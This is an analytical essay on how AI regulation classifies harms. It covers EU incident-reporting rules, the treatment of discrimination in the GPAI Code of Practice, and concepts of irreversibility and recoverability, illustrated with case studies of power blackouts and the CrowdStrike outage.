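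The contrast is weaker in practice than on paper. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) proposes to read the rights clause narrowly, because authorities might otherwise receive many reports that need no action. Providers would report only infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale". Scale therefore matters here too, though the guidance sets no numerical threshold. It gives three examples: a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, a credit-scoring system that excludes people with names from a certain region, and a biometric system that often misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds.

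The hiring case would probably qualify if the rejections were unlawful and numerous enough. It would not matter that a human made the final decision, because the guidance treats a recruitment tool as an indirect cause when it screens out qualified people over their gender or ethnicity and the employer looks only at those who passed.

Whether the grid attack counts as irreversible depends on what the attackers break. The draft counts a disruption as irreversible if, for example, physical infrastructure has to be rebuilt, a disabled substation would take years to replace, or lost financial or patient records cannot be reliably restored. A two-day power cut that left the equipment intact would not meet this test, but the destruction of large transformers might. Either attack would count as serious if people died. However, these reports would come from providers of high-risk systems. If the attackers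 used a general-purpose model, its developer would have a separate duty, not covered by the draft, to report to the AI Office.

Reporting deadlines also depend on the type of harm. A provider has at most two days to report an irreversible disruption of infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for most other serious incidents. The infrastructure deadline is shorter than the one for deaths, presumably because other operators may need to protect themselves. A provider that cannot yet tell whether the damage is irreversible should still send an initial report.

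Discrimination normally falls under the 15-day limit. But the two-day limit also applies to a serious incident that is a "widespread infringement", which includes the same unlawful practice by one operator in at least three member states at the same time. In the hiring case, if employers in France, Poland and Spain all used one vendor's biased model, the vendor might have only two days to report it, the same as the provider of a failed grid-control system.

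### Discrimination in the Code of Practice

The Act does not list the systemic risks that developers of advanced models have to assess. Independent experts listed them in a Code of Practice, a voluntary document that helps developers show they comply. The experts wrote three drafts and a final version between November 2024 and July 2025, and discrimination was on the main list only in the first two drafts.

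The AI Office published the first draft of the code on 14 November 2024, according to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Large-scale illegal discrimination was one of six systemic risks in that draft, alongside cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, and persuasion and manipulation. The draft also listed attributes for describing risks, such as how fast and how visibly they develop, but reversibility was not among them.

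The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed discrimination as one of five "selected" risks. Its examples included the use of models in high-stakes automated decisions that affect large numbers of people, and a single model that passes illegal discriminatory patterns on to many products built on it. The second example resembles the hiring case, but with a bigger model. The draft excluded deliberate misuse, so the entry was about a model's own tendencies.

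This draft also introduced irreversibility as one of the considerations the drafters had used to choose the risks. They evidently did not think this consideration ruled out discrimination.

The third draft, published on 11 March 2025, moved discrimination from the main list to a list of optional risks, according to *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), a critique from the digital-rights group Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT). The drafters accepted that these risks were serious but thought them "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", including data protection law and the EU's rules for online platforms. Developers would consider an optional risk if it was reasonably foreseeable, but would select it for full assessment only if it was specific to the high-impact capabilities of their models.

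The final version, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), has four specified systemic risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

Developers who sign the Code must always consider these four. They must also list other possible systemic risks, drawing on examples that include non-discrimination. The Code also names "discriminatory bias" as a model tendency that can be a source of systemic risk. A company can therefore conclude that discrimination is a systemic risk of its model, but the Code decides this in advance only for the four risks, such as cyberattacks.

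The final Code lists "difficult or impossible to reverse" as one of six "contributing" characteristics of a systemic risk, meaning that the changes would be permanent or would take extraordinary effort, resources or time to put right. Being hard to reverse is neither necessary nor sufficient for a risk to qualify. The essential characteristics are that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant effect on the EU market, and can spread at scale.

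The drafters said they moved discrimination because they thought other laws were a better place for it and because they read the Act as covering only risks that come from the most advanced capabilities. Small, old models can discriminate too, as the one in the hiring case did. Neither stated reason concerned whether anyone could undo the harm.

CDT objected that some discrimination does come from advanced capabilities. It cited research in which larger language models understood African American English better but could be more prejudiced against its speakers. It also argued that the most capable models are dangerous partly because many products rely on them, which can make an old problem much bigger without any new capability.

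The drafters have the better argument on the wording, because the Act defines a systemic risk as "specific to" high-impact capabilities. But the same definition mentions fundamental rights, and the Act's preamble lists harmful bias and discrimination as an example of a systemic risk. These passages are hard to reconcile with a reading under which discrimination rarely qualifies.

The claim that other laws would address discrimination better looks weaker now than when it was made. CDT mainly objected that most of the Act's other duties fall on companies that build or use AI *systems*, who may be unable to correct a bias in the underlying *model* and may know little about how its developer trained it. The EU's rules for very large online platforms apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Act does have detailed rules for systems in some areas, including hiring,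 but eight months after the third draft the Commission proposed to delay them. Between August 2025 and December 2027, model developers have duties on systemic risk, while the high-risk rules on hiring software do not yet apply.

### Britain and the United States

When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute and left bias to other programmes, it affected what the government's best-known AI testers study. A rejected applicant can still bring a claim under the Equality Act 2010, which the decision did not change.

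The US government made a similar change in June 2025, when it renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Commerce Department told the centre to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

Federal policy on discrimination itself has changed more. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability (liability without proof of intent) as far as possible. The order directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing such liability. A president cannot repeal Title VII, so private lawsuits can continue.

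The order's premise is that disparate-impact liability is unfair because it pushes employers to take race into account to avoid being sued. It was not a judgement that biased algorithms are a small or easily repaired harm. On that view of liability, there may be nothing wrong with a hiring model that recommends too few Black applicants to pass the four-fifths test, if nobody intended the result. A government that sorts harms by the right at stake has to decide what the right protects, and disagreement over that is harder to settle than disagreement over whether a catastrophe starts at 50 deaths or 100.

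Colorado took an approach closer to Europe's. Its AI Act of 2024 would require companies that develop or use AI for "consequential" decisions, including those about jobs, loans, housing and health care, to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The definition covered unlawful differential impact as well as differential treatment, and set no minimum number of victims. The law was due to take effect in February 2026, but in August 2025 legislators postponed it to 30 June 2026, which gave them another session to revise it. The 2024 text may therefore not reflect what companies must do now.

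### Does a separate class demote everyday harms?

Human-rights groups argue that a special class for catastrophes takes attention and money away from people whom AI is already harming. The AI company Hugging Face warned in *EU AI Act*, its comment on the Code's first draft, that risks with more recent evidence would probably be under-resourced. After the third draft, CAIDP, a policy group that took part in the drafting, complained that the text was moving further from the Act's spirit and from the protection of fundamental rights.

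CDT makes a more specific version of the argument, based on the third draft's requirements rather than on limited attention. Under that draft, developers had to define levels of risk for each selected risk, including a level they would not accept, but they didn't have to set such a limit for optional risks. Outside assessors would examine only the systemic risks that the developer had identified. If a company left discrimination, an optional risk, off its list, no outsider would check that choice, and no one might look for the harm at all.

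The usual reply is that governments can address both discrimination and catastrophic risk. Different people do the work, under different laws, and an incident-reporting system or a right to inspect a model's documentation helps an equality body as well as a security agency. In California, for example, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, a law on catastrophic risks from frontier AI, on 29 September 2025, and the state's new civil rights rules on automated hiring systems took effect two days later.

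AI ethics and AI safety researchers mostly ignore each other's work. Those in AI ethics have long studied injustice and present harms, while those in AI safety mainly try to anticipate the risks of more capable systems. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers, about half from each field. They used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns, and classed 95.4% of the papers as "disengagement". Of the other 163 papers, 72 acknowledged the other field while keeping to their own agenda, 59 tried to connect the two, and only 32 tried to discredit the other field.

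The 95.4% figure may exaggerate the hostility. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tension, but a paper gets the lowest engagement score just for not mentioning the other field. Biological weapons may be irrelevant to a technical paper on measuring bias in credit scores.

They also found that both fields worry about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. But they warn that if one group handles fairness and another handles safety, problems that involve both can be missed. A flaw in a model that many employers and banks rely on might be such a problem, because it could be both a security weakness and a source of discrimination.

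*Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the best direct test of whether talk of catastrophe distracts the public. In three preregistered online survey experiments, 10,800 participants in total read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits, and then said how worried they were about various harms. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms. Participants were much more worried about the immediate harms to begin with.

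This is good evidence against the idea that worrying more about one AI risk makes people worry less about another. It is weaker evidence about governments, which have fixed budgets. An institute that assigns 20 more researchers to bioweapons has to take them, or the money to hire them, from other work, such as research on bias. A few headlines in a survey also influence people much less than years of lobbying and news coverage do.

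The policy changes of 2025 do not all support the human-rights critique either. Britain fits it best, because ministers narrowed an institute's remit to security and excluded bias in the same announcement. The US order on disparate impact doesn't fit, because it arose from objections to the legal doctrine and would presumably have been issued even if nobody had worried about AI catastrophes. Two drafts of the Code of Practice listed discrimination alongside cyberattacks, so including catastrophic risks did not by itself push discrimination off the list. Finding out how often one class of harm takes resources from the other would require comparing the budgets, staff and enforcement records of the agencies involved before and after such changes.

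## What "irreversible" means

The Rio Declaration of 1992, an international statement of environmental principles, refers to threats of "serious or irreversible damage". People who write AI policy now use the word "irreversible" too, often without making clear what they mean, and environmental scientists are not much clearer. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2024) screened the full text of 996 articles and found 91 in which one of the two concepts mattered to the research. About three-quarters of these gave no definition. Another 319 articles used the words only in passing, and more than a third of those contained a warning.

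People often seem to use "irreversible" both to describe a change and to condemn it. Someone who calls an AI takeover of a power grid irreversible may mean that engineers could never restore the grid, or only that a takeover would be terrible.

### Three senses

Time runs one way, so every event is literally irreversible. The legal scholar Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, gives the example of a man who plays tennis one afternoon instead of working and never gets the afternoon back. Whether an act counts as irreversible therefore depends on how narrowly one describes it. Nobody can change the fact that a government built a highway in May, but somebody can later remove the highway.

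Every harm is irreversible in the literal sense, because the past can't be changed, so that sense doesn't help distinguish between harms. Policymakers usually mean that restoring the earlier state is impossible or impractical. That is a matter of degree, since people can regrow a felled forest with enough money and time. This definition also doesn't explain why irreversibility should matter separately from the size of the harm. A permanent injury is worse than a temporary one, but a regulator could allow for that by counting it as a larger harm. Sunstein thinks there are two further ideas behind the word, one from economics and one from ethics.

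In economics, a decision is irreversible if it greatly narrows later choices for a long time, as the economist Claude Henry defined it in 1974. A decision can be irreversible in this sense without harming anyone. A company that spends $10 million on advertising cannot get the money back, whereas one that buys bonds can sell them. Economists who use the word this way argue that it is worth paying something to keep a choice open until more is known (option value). The same reasoning applies to precautions, because a company that builds a testing laboratory to satisfy a regulator may not recover the cost if the danger turns out to be imaginary.

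In the uniqueness sense, a loss is irreversible because nothing else, including money, can replace what was lost. Engineers might substitute an artificial watercourse for a wild river and keep the same water flowing, but people who valued the river for its origins and history would still consider it lost. Sunstein calls such goods incommensurable, meaning people do not value them on the same scale as money. They are not infinitely valuable, and people routinely trade them off. Parents take some precautions to protect their children and decline others, without thinking of a child as equivalent to a sum of money.

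Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, applied the same two ideas to public health, including avian flu and the overuse of antibiotics. Manson (2007) instead separates thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of irreversibility, and asks whether each is purely descriptive or partly a value judgement. Sunstein's division is more useful to a regulator because the two ideas help with different decisions.

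A regulator deciding *when* to act needs the economic sense. Before a developer releases a model, the regulator has to ask whether anyone could still correct a mistake after the release, once they have learned more. The uniqueness sense matters more for deciding whether compensation is enough. If nothing can replace what victims lose, a rule that lets companies cause the harm and pay afterwards leaves the victims worse off even when the companies pay in full. But Sunstein concedes that the uniqueness sense does not determine how much to spend on prevention. The US Department of Transportation still needs its value for a statistical life, although nobody thinks that sum replaces a dead person.

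An official who handles incident reports may need neither idea, because applying the EU's clause on infrastructure mainly requires knowing whether the system can be restored and how long that would take.

### Irreversible for whom, and by when?

A death caused by an AI system is irreversible for the person who died and for their family, but it isn't a catastrophe for their country. Even the 51 deaths that would meet California's threshold would leave the state's institutions intact. Catastrophes and discrimination may both be rightly called irreversible, because people who say it of catastrophes are often thinking of a society or of humanity, while people who say it of discrimination are usually thinking of a person.

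A group can also suffer a loss that doesn't show up in any one member's life. If children stop learning a minority language, each of them may live a full life in another language, but the community loses its language when the last speakers die.

Recovery often depends on outside help. A region without power can borrow crews and transformers from its neighbours, and a bankrupt family can get help from the state. Humanity as a whole has no one outside it to help, which is a reason to treat a worldwide loss as more than the sum of many regional ones, however much each life is worth.

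Whether a change counts as irreversible also depends on the timescale. Buhr and colleagues quote two definitions from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. In its fifth assessment, the IPCC called a change irreversible on a given timescale if natural recovery takes substantially longer than the change took. In its sixth, it instead compared the time natural recovery takes with "the time scale of interest".

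The older definition would work badly for AI. If attackers black out a region in one minute and engineers restore power a day later, recovery has taken 1,440 times as long as the damage, but few people would call the blackout irreversible. The newer definition avoids this problem, but someone has to choose the timescale, and a day without power that is short for an energy ministry may be far too long for a patient on a home ventilator. Both definitions also cover only recovery by natural processes, but people have to repair a power grid.

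Choosing a timescale is partly an ethical decision. Buhr and colleagues describe studies that separate a "political time horizon" of less than a century from an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. Melted ice sheets may return on a geological timescale, but calling the melting reversible for that reason treats the species that die out in the meantime as dispensable. A government could make a similar mistake about biased hiring systems. If the labour market took ten years to absorb everyone such a system rejected, an economist looking back over a century would see a brief disturbance, even though ten years is a quarter of a 40-year career.

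Some changes are irreversible on any timescale. Buhr and colleagues call these "categorical" or "terminal", and their standard example is extinction. Other changes are irreversible only relative to human concerns. Apart from deaths, most AI harms that people call irreversible are of this second kind.

### Severity and reversibility

Severity and reversibility are separate questions, so there are four possible combinations. The grid below uses the casualty and damage thresholds in recent US laws to classify severity and ignores the laws' other conditions. All four examples are hypothetical.

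| | People can restore the earlier state | Nobody can restore the earlier state |
|---|---|---|
| **Below the line** | A CV filter wrongly rejects an applicant, and the employer interviews her the next day | An AI triage tool overlooks a heart attack, and the patient dies |
| **Above the line** | AI agents take $2 billion from a payment system overnight, and banks cancel the transfers | Terrorists use an AI model to make a pathogen that kills thousands of people |

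The usual defence of a separate class for catastrophes works well for the CV filter and the pathogen, but it is harder to apply to the triage tool and the theft. If irreversibility were the reason for acting early, the triage tool would deserve earlier action than the theft, yet a law with a casualty and damage threshold puts the theft first. A lawmaker could defend that order on grounds of severity rather than irreversibility, because an attack that takes $2 billion might do much more harm next time.

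An irreversible change is a reason for precaution only if it is harmful enough to matter. Sunstein gives the example of losing a wisdom tooth, which is irreversible but which nobody wants a special policy to prevent.

A reversible harm can also become irreversible if people detect it too late. If the thieves turn the $2 billion into untraceable assets before anyone notices, the banks can no longer cancel the transfers. If the employer discovers the faulty CV filter after three years instead of one day, the applicant cannot get those years back. Governments can use audits and incident reporting to help people detect harms sooner.

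The grid case falls into two cells if engineers fully repair the grid but someone dies because of the blackout, so neither "reversible" nor "irreversible" describes the whole event.

### Irreparable harm in US courts

American judges have to decide whether a harm is "irreparable" when a plaintiff asks for a preliminary injunction, a court order that stops some conduct until the court has decided the case. Under the Supreme Court's 2008 decision in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, plaintiffs must show that they are likely to win and likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favours them, and that the order is in the public interest. *Beyond Elrod* (Kim, 2025) defines irreparable harm as damage that a court cannot adequately compensate after its final judgment.

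Courts treat a harm as irreparable when money would not be an adequate remedy, whether or not the harm is permanent. If a fire destroys a company's delivery vans, the vans are gone forever, but the harm is reparable because the company can buy others with the damages. A very short interference with free speech, however, can be irreparable. In *Elrod v. Burns* (1976), a case about public employees who lost their jobs or faced dismissal over their political affiliation, the Supreme Court held that losing First Amendment freedoms is irreparable "for even minimal periods of time".

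The Court did not properly explain why. Kim suggests that these rights are intangible and that nobody can put a monetary value on them. Sunstein (2017), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, adds that even if something can be done to restore a loss, outsiders may never know whether it was enough. A judge who has to compensate someone for a missed demonstration, for example, has no market price to use. So a court may treat even a small harm as irreparable because the court cannot measure it.

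Lower courts have extended the idea to other civil rights. According to DiSarro (2013), most federal appeals courts presume irreparable injury in constitutional cases, so getting an injunction often depends on whether the plaintiff is likely to win. The Second Circuit has applied the presumption to every constitutional right, while the Third Circuit limits it to the First Amendment. Kim found that the Ninth Circuit presumes irreparable harm in cases about the right to bear arms, but the D.C. Circuit does not.

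Those cases are about what governments do. Someone rejected by a private employer's software would normally sue under a statute such as Title VII, where the precedents are mixed. In *Sampson v. Murray* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned an order that had kept a probationary federal employee in her job while she challenged her dismissal. It held that a temporary loss of income is not usually irreparable, because the employee can recover the pay later. Having few savings or trouble finding another job would not change that, though the Court allowed for exceptions in "genuinely extraordinary" situations. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Civil Resource Manual 214. Injunctions* cites the case for a general rule that losing only money is not an irreparable injury.

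Under the Fifth Circuit's *Middleton-Keirn v. Stone* (1981), however, courts presume irreparable injury when private-sector employees seek a preliminary injunction in a Title VII discrimination case. Courts probably would not apply that presumption everywhere today. The decision is much older than *Winter*, and in 1987 the Supreme Court rejected a similar presumption for environmental harm as "contrary to traditional equitable principles". The Court added that money can seldom adequately remedy an environmental injury, so plaintiffs could still prove irreparable harm on the facts.

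A more recent discrimination case involved Fearless Fund, which ran a $20,000 grant contest open only to businesses owned by Black women. The American Alliance for Equal Rights sued under section 1981, a federal law against race discrimination in contracts. A trial judge found no irreparable harm, but the Eleventh Circuit (2024) reversed. The majority quoted an earlier description of race discrimination as "essentially irremediable". It also held that each lost opportunity to enter was an irreparable injury, because it prevented the Alliance's members from competing for the money and for the mentorship and business opportunities that might follow. Judge Rosenbaum dissented, arguing that the members had shown no genuine interest in entering and so had not shown any injury.

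An economist could easily price the cash part of that lost opportunity. If 200 equally strong businesses entered, each one's chance at the prize would be worth $100. The mentorship is harder to value, but companies do pay for business advice. A court can therefore find a harm irreparable even when economists would call it compensable. The EU's Article 7 rule on harm to fundamental rights has a similar effect.

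The Eleventh Circuit's reasoning seems to fit the hiring case, because an applicant whom software filters out never gets to compete for the job either. But Fearless Fund excluded people openly by race. A plaintiff whose only evidence is a statistical disparity would find it harder to show that she is likely to win, and unless she showed that, she would not get the injunction even if her loss were irreparable.

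Judges have also used injunctions to keep a decision open, which is closer to the economic sense of irreversibility. In *Sierra Club v. Marsh* (1989), an environmental case that Sunstein discusses, then-appeals court judge Stephen Breyer observed that officials are reluctant to tear down a project once they have built it. If they approve it before studying its effects, the study may come too late to change their decision. A police department that has trained all its officers to use a facial recognition system might be just as reluctant to give it up after a critical audit.

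Injunctions are still not a good model for catastrophe policy, because the harm has to be likely. Under the Department of Justice's manual, it must also be immediate and non-speculative. A person who fears that AI agents will one day seize the power grid would probably fail that test, even though the harm could be far larger and more permanent than a lost place in a contest.

### Four hard examples

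Suppose a facial recognition system matches the wrong man to a robbery, and the police hold him for 30 hours. A court can declare the arrest unlawful and award him money, but it cannot give him back the time, and most people do not think of their liberty as something to sell. The record of the arrest may do more lasting damage. Justice William O. Douglas, dissenting in *Sampson*, noted that an arrest goes into data banks even when the police have the wrong person. At the time, Illinois returned fingerprints to people it released without a conviction, but had no way to retrieve records it had already sent to other police forces or private individuals. If employers find such a record, it narrows the man's choices for years, so the harm to him is also irreversible in the economic sense. For society, the harm from one false arrest is small and mostly correctable.

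A hospital can restore a lost medical record from a backup, but it cannot make a leaked one secret again. Nor can a patient replace a diagnosis the way a bank replaces a stolen card number. The patient permanently loses the choice of whom to tell, so the leak is irreversible in both the economic and the uniqueness sense, even if nobody ever misuses the information. Courts already accept this reasoning when a business faces a commercial loss. Kim's example of a proper use of a preliminary injunction is a trade secret case, where the owner could permanently lose a competitive advantage if the secret were misused further.

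Publishing a model's weights is the clearest example of a decision that is irreversible in the economic sense. Once thousands of people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't delete their copies or make them install a safety fix. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can still publish them next year. Researchers would permanently lose a year of work with the model, but the developer would keep the choice of whether to publish. Publication destroys nothing unique, though, and may do no harm at all. Its irreversibility is a reason to check carefully before publishing, but it isn't evidence that the model is dangerous.

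The extinction of a species is irreversible in every sense. The animals are gone, nobody can study or use them later, and many people would say that nothing replaces them. If a laboratory bred a close copy from preserved DNA, it might restore some of the economic value, but someone who valued the species for its natural history could object to the copy for the same reason as to the artificial river. Even so, preventing the extinction of one obscure beetle would not justify unlimited spending, and few people would call its loss a catastrophe. A wild species usually has no owner, so its loss probably would not count as property damage under California's SB 53.

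## Recoverability: how long repair takes and what it leaves undone

Policymakers can judge a harm's recoverability by how long repair takes, how much it costs and how much loss remains afterwards. A harm can rate well on one of these measures and badly on another. A company might need three months and $50 million to rebuild its computer network completely after a cyberattack. A utility might reconnect every home within a day at very little cost, but too late to save some patients.

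### The resilience curve

Engineers study recovery by plotting how well a system works before, during and after a shock. *Unraveling Fundamental Properties of Power System Resilience Curves using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2023) traces this plot, called the resilience curve, to work on earthquakes by Bruneau and others in 2003. The vertical axis might show the percentage of customers who have power. The curve is flat at 100%, drops when the shock hits, may stay low for a while, and then climbs as people make repairs.

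The total loss is the area between normal function and actual function. If Q(t) is the percentage of normal function at time t, the shock hits at time t₀ and recovery is complete at time t₁, then:

total loss = ∫ (100% − Q(t)) dt, from t₀ to t₁

If function drops all at once and recovers in a straight line, this area is a triangle, so the loss is half the depth of the drop multiplied by the recovery time. For a power cut, the area equals the total number of customer-hours without power, as *Resiliency metrics quantifying emergency response in a distribution system* (2025) explains.

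Suppose a total blackout cuts power to all 1 million customers in a region, and engineers reconnect them at a steady rate over 10 hours. The loss is ½ × 1,000,000 × 10, or 5 million customer-hours. In a partial blackout, only 200,000 customers lose power, but reconnecting them at a steady rate takes 100 hours. The loss is then ½ × 200,000 × 100, or 10 million customer-hours. If each customer-hour costs $10, the total blackout costs $50 million and the partial one $100 million, though the total blackout would probably get much more attention.

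The area can hide important differences. Koenig, Carwehl and Imrie (2025) point out in *RESMETRIC* that a deep, short drop and a shallow, long one can have exactly the same area. One alternative they describe is to measure the time a system spends below some minimum level. If the region's emergency services can cope as long as 30% of customers have power, the total blackout is worse by this measure, because power is below that level for the first three hours and never falls below it in the partial blackout.

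A constant $10 per hour is also unrealistic, because food in a fridge survives a short power cut but not a long one. The area also doesn't depend on who bears the loss. The 200,000 customers in the partial blackout go without power for 50 hours on average. If the utility could rotate the cuts among all 1 million customers, each would lose power for 10 hours on average, but the total would be the same.

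It can also be hard to say when recovery ends. In *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment*, Strzoda, Grochla and Muñoz-Carpena (2026) warn that when analysts mark the stages of a curve by hand, the results depend on the analyst. One of their datasets comes from a simulation of an airport in a storm. When the storm passes, the runways return to normal capacity, but the airport needs more time to clear the queue of aircraft. Measuring runway capacity would therefore show a shorter disruption than measuring the queue.

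### What stopped, and how long repair took

Well-documented outages give some idea of how quickly people can repair infrastructure, although AI did not cause any of the ones described here.

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. Staff restored it within about six hours by switching to manual operation, according to Hunton's *NERC Report Highlights Lessons Learned from Ukraine Electric Utility Cyber Attack*, a law firm's summary of an industry report. Customers therefore lost at most about 1.35 million customer-hours of power. But all three companies were still running "under constrained operations" in February 2016, according to CISA's alert *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*. Measuring recovery only by the number of customers with power would miss these at least two months of reduced control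 over the networks. The alert does not estimate the cost.

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled flights, emergency call centres stopped working, bankers could not process trades and hospitals could not keep appointments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The July 19th Global IT Outages* (2024). TechTarget's *Explaining the largest IT outage in history and what's next* reports that insurers estimated the losses of US Fortune 500 companies at $5.4 billion.

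Recovery times varied widely. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals whose internet-facing systems the researchers were already scanning. About 58% of hospital services recovered within six hours, but 8% were down for more than 48 hours. Some of the affected systems monitored fetuses or let doctors view medical images. The internet scans show only whether a system responded, so they don't prove that any patient was harmed. Most airlines recovered quickly, but Delta took until 25 July and cancelled more than 7,000 flights, affecting 1.3 million passengers. Delta later sued CrowdStrike over losses of about $500 million.

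At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. The blackout affected about 60 million people, according to PISM's *Consequences of the Iberian Blackout Stretch across Europe*. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary by the association of European grid operators, describes it as Europe's most severe in over 20 years. ENTSO-E's expert panel attributed it to a combination of technical causes, including gaps in voltage control.

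The 2025 Iberian blackout lasted about 10, 16 or 22 hours, depending on what counts as the end. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. Those figures match Power Peak Digest's times for when operators had restored the high-voltage networks: 00:22 in Portugal and 04:00 in Spain. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, describe an interruption of about ten hours, but also say that power in Spain was not fully restored until 11:00 the next morning.

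Those times allow a rough estimate of the area. Spain had 55% of its supply back at 22:55, according to *Blackout in Spain*, a study of emergency medical services, and 99% of demand at 07:00. Joining the points with straight lines gives a loss equal to about 9.4 hours of complete blackout. For 60 million people, that would be around 560 million person-hours, over a hundred times the Ukrainian loss even counting each Ukrainian customer as three people. The real Iberian figure could be quite different, since recovery did not follow straight lines and Portugal recovered faster.

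Estimates of the blackout's cost differ more than fivefold. Spain's economy minister gave a preliminary upper limit of €800 million for Spain, about half of it from lower consumer spending (Catalan News, *Spain estimates blackout losses at up to €800m*, 2025). Spain's main business lobby estimated €1.6 billion (Powell, *Spain, Portugal count toll from mass blackout*, 2025), and the investment bank RBC estimated €2.25 billion to €4.5 billion (quoted by the energy research group EPRINC, 2026). Some of the lost spending may have come back within days, because a family that could not buy a washing machine on Monday could buy one on Wednesday. Little of the cost would count as property damage under the $1 billion test in recent US laws.

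The deaths are the irreparable part of the loss, and their number is uncertain. Officials reported eight. Konstantinoudis and Riou compared actual deaths with the number expected without a blackout, based on records from 2010 to 2024. They estimated 167 extra deaths in Spain on the day of the blackout and the two days after it, with a plausible range of 28 to 300. More than half were among women aged 85 or over. Over the full week, the estimate fell to 72, with a range from 202 fewer deaths than expected to 319 more.

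One explanation is that the blackout brought forward the deaths of very frail people by a few days. Another is that deaths vary enough over a week to hide an increase of this size. The choice of method could also matter legally. If an AI system had caused the blackout, the official count would be well below California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, but the three-day estimate would be well above it.

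### AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure in 2026

In August 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and other US agencies warned that hackers were using AI-generated tools to target industrial controllers, the small computers that run pumps and other machinery in the energy, water and farming industries (Greig 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). They called the threat active rather than theoretical and said attacks could disrupt industrial processes, damage equipment, cause safety incidents and spread to connected systems. The activity they described was scouting and preparation.

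In its December warning about automated attacks, the FBI did not identify the attackers or the agencies they had targeted. People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a summary of news coverage of the warning.

Skinner reported that outages hit Microsoft platforms and several federal agencies in the weeks before the FBI's warning, and that officials attributed most of them to technical problems rather than attacks. The cause affects recovery because operators can restart a system as soon as they have fixed an ordinary fault, but after an attack they must first check that the intruders have gone and that the controls still work as intended.

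Damage to equipment would slow recovery more than any other effect on the agencies' list. An operator can reinstall software in hours or days, but may have to wait years for a large machine.

### What makes recovery fail

Some repairs depend on the system that has broken. Most power stations need electricity to start, so after a total blackout operators must begin with the few that can start by themselves, often hydroelectric plants. They use these to power small "islands" of the grid and then join the islands together. In Spain the first attempts failed, but eight islands were running by 15:30. *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain*, a notice from the EU energy regulator ACER, says that links to France and Morocco also helped.

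The CrowdStrike outage had a similar problem, because a computer that crashes whenever it starts may be unable to download the fix. Tully and colleagues say that technicians had to repair each affected machine by hand, but the Congressional Research Service says most customers could reboot and receive the new file. The Congressional Research Service published its account four days after the outage, when many organisations were still recovering. Manual repair would also help explain why some hospital services were down for more than two days. An operator that relied on AI agents to diagnose faults could have the same problem if an attack disabled the agents.

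Recovery is also harder when many places fail at once, because the neighbours who would normally lend crews and equipment need them too. In April 2025, by contrast, the rest of Europe's grid was working normally. Suppose each of ten utilities has a 1% chance of needing outside help in a given week. If their failures are independent, the chance that all ten need it in the same week is practically zero. If the failures all come from one flaw in software that every utility uses, it is close to 1%. AI agents could make simultaneous failures more likely by letting a small group of attackers work on many targets at once. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix flaws, so it is unclear which effect will be larger.

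Spare parts are a third constraint. Large transformers are usually made to order for a particular site. In mid-2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average delivery time in the US at 128 weeks for a power transformer and 144 weeks for the kind that connects a power station to the grid. If 100,000 customers had no electricity for 128 weeks, they would lose about 2.2 billion customer-hours, roughly four times the estimate for the whole Iberian blackout. The actual loss would be much smaller, because engineers would reroute power, move spare transformers from elsewhere and ration what was left. But a utility that has two spares and loses ten transformers would still be short of capacity for a long time. Under the European Commission's draft guidance, a substation that takes years to replace counts as irreversibly disrupted, so the same attack could count as reversible if the utility had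 enough spares.

An adversary can also stay and strike again. When an attack forces hospitals to work without their computers, the disruption lasts more than 24 days on average and costs about $10 million, according to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a commentary on the CrowdStrike incident. The median hospital organisation whose patient-record connections failed in the CrowdStrike outage had them back in 5.1 hours. The comparison is loose because the first figure is an average for serious attacks and the second is a median that includes brief disruptions. But the extra work of removing an intruder and checking every system before using it again probably explains at least part of the hundredfold gap.

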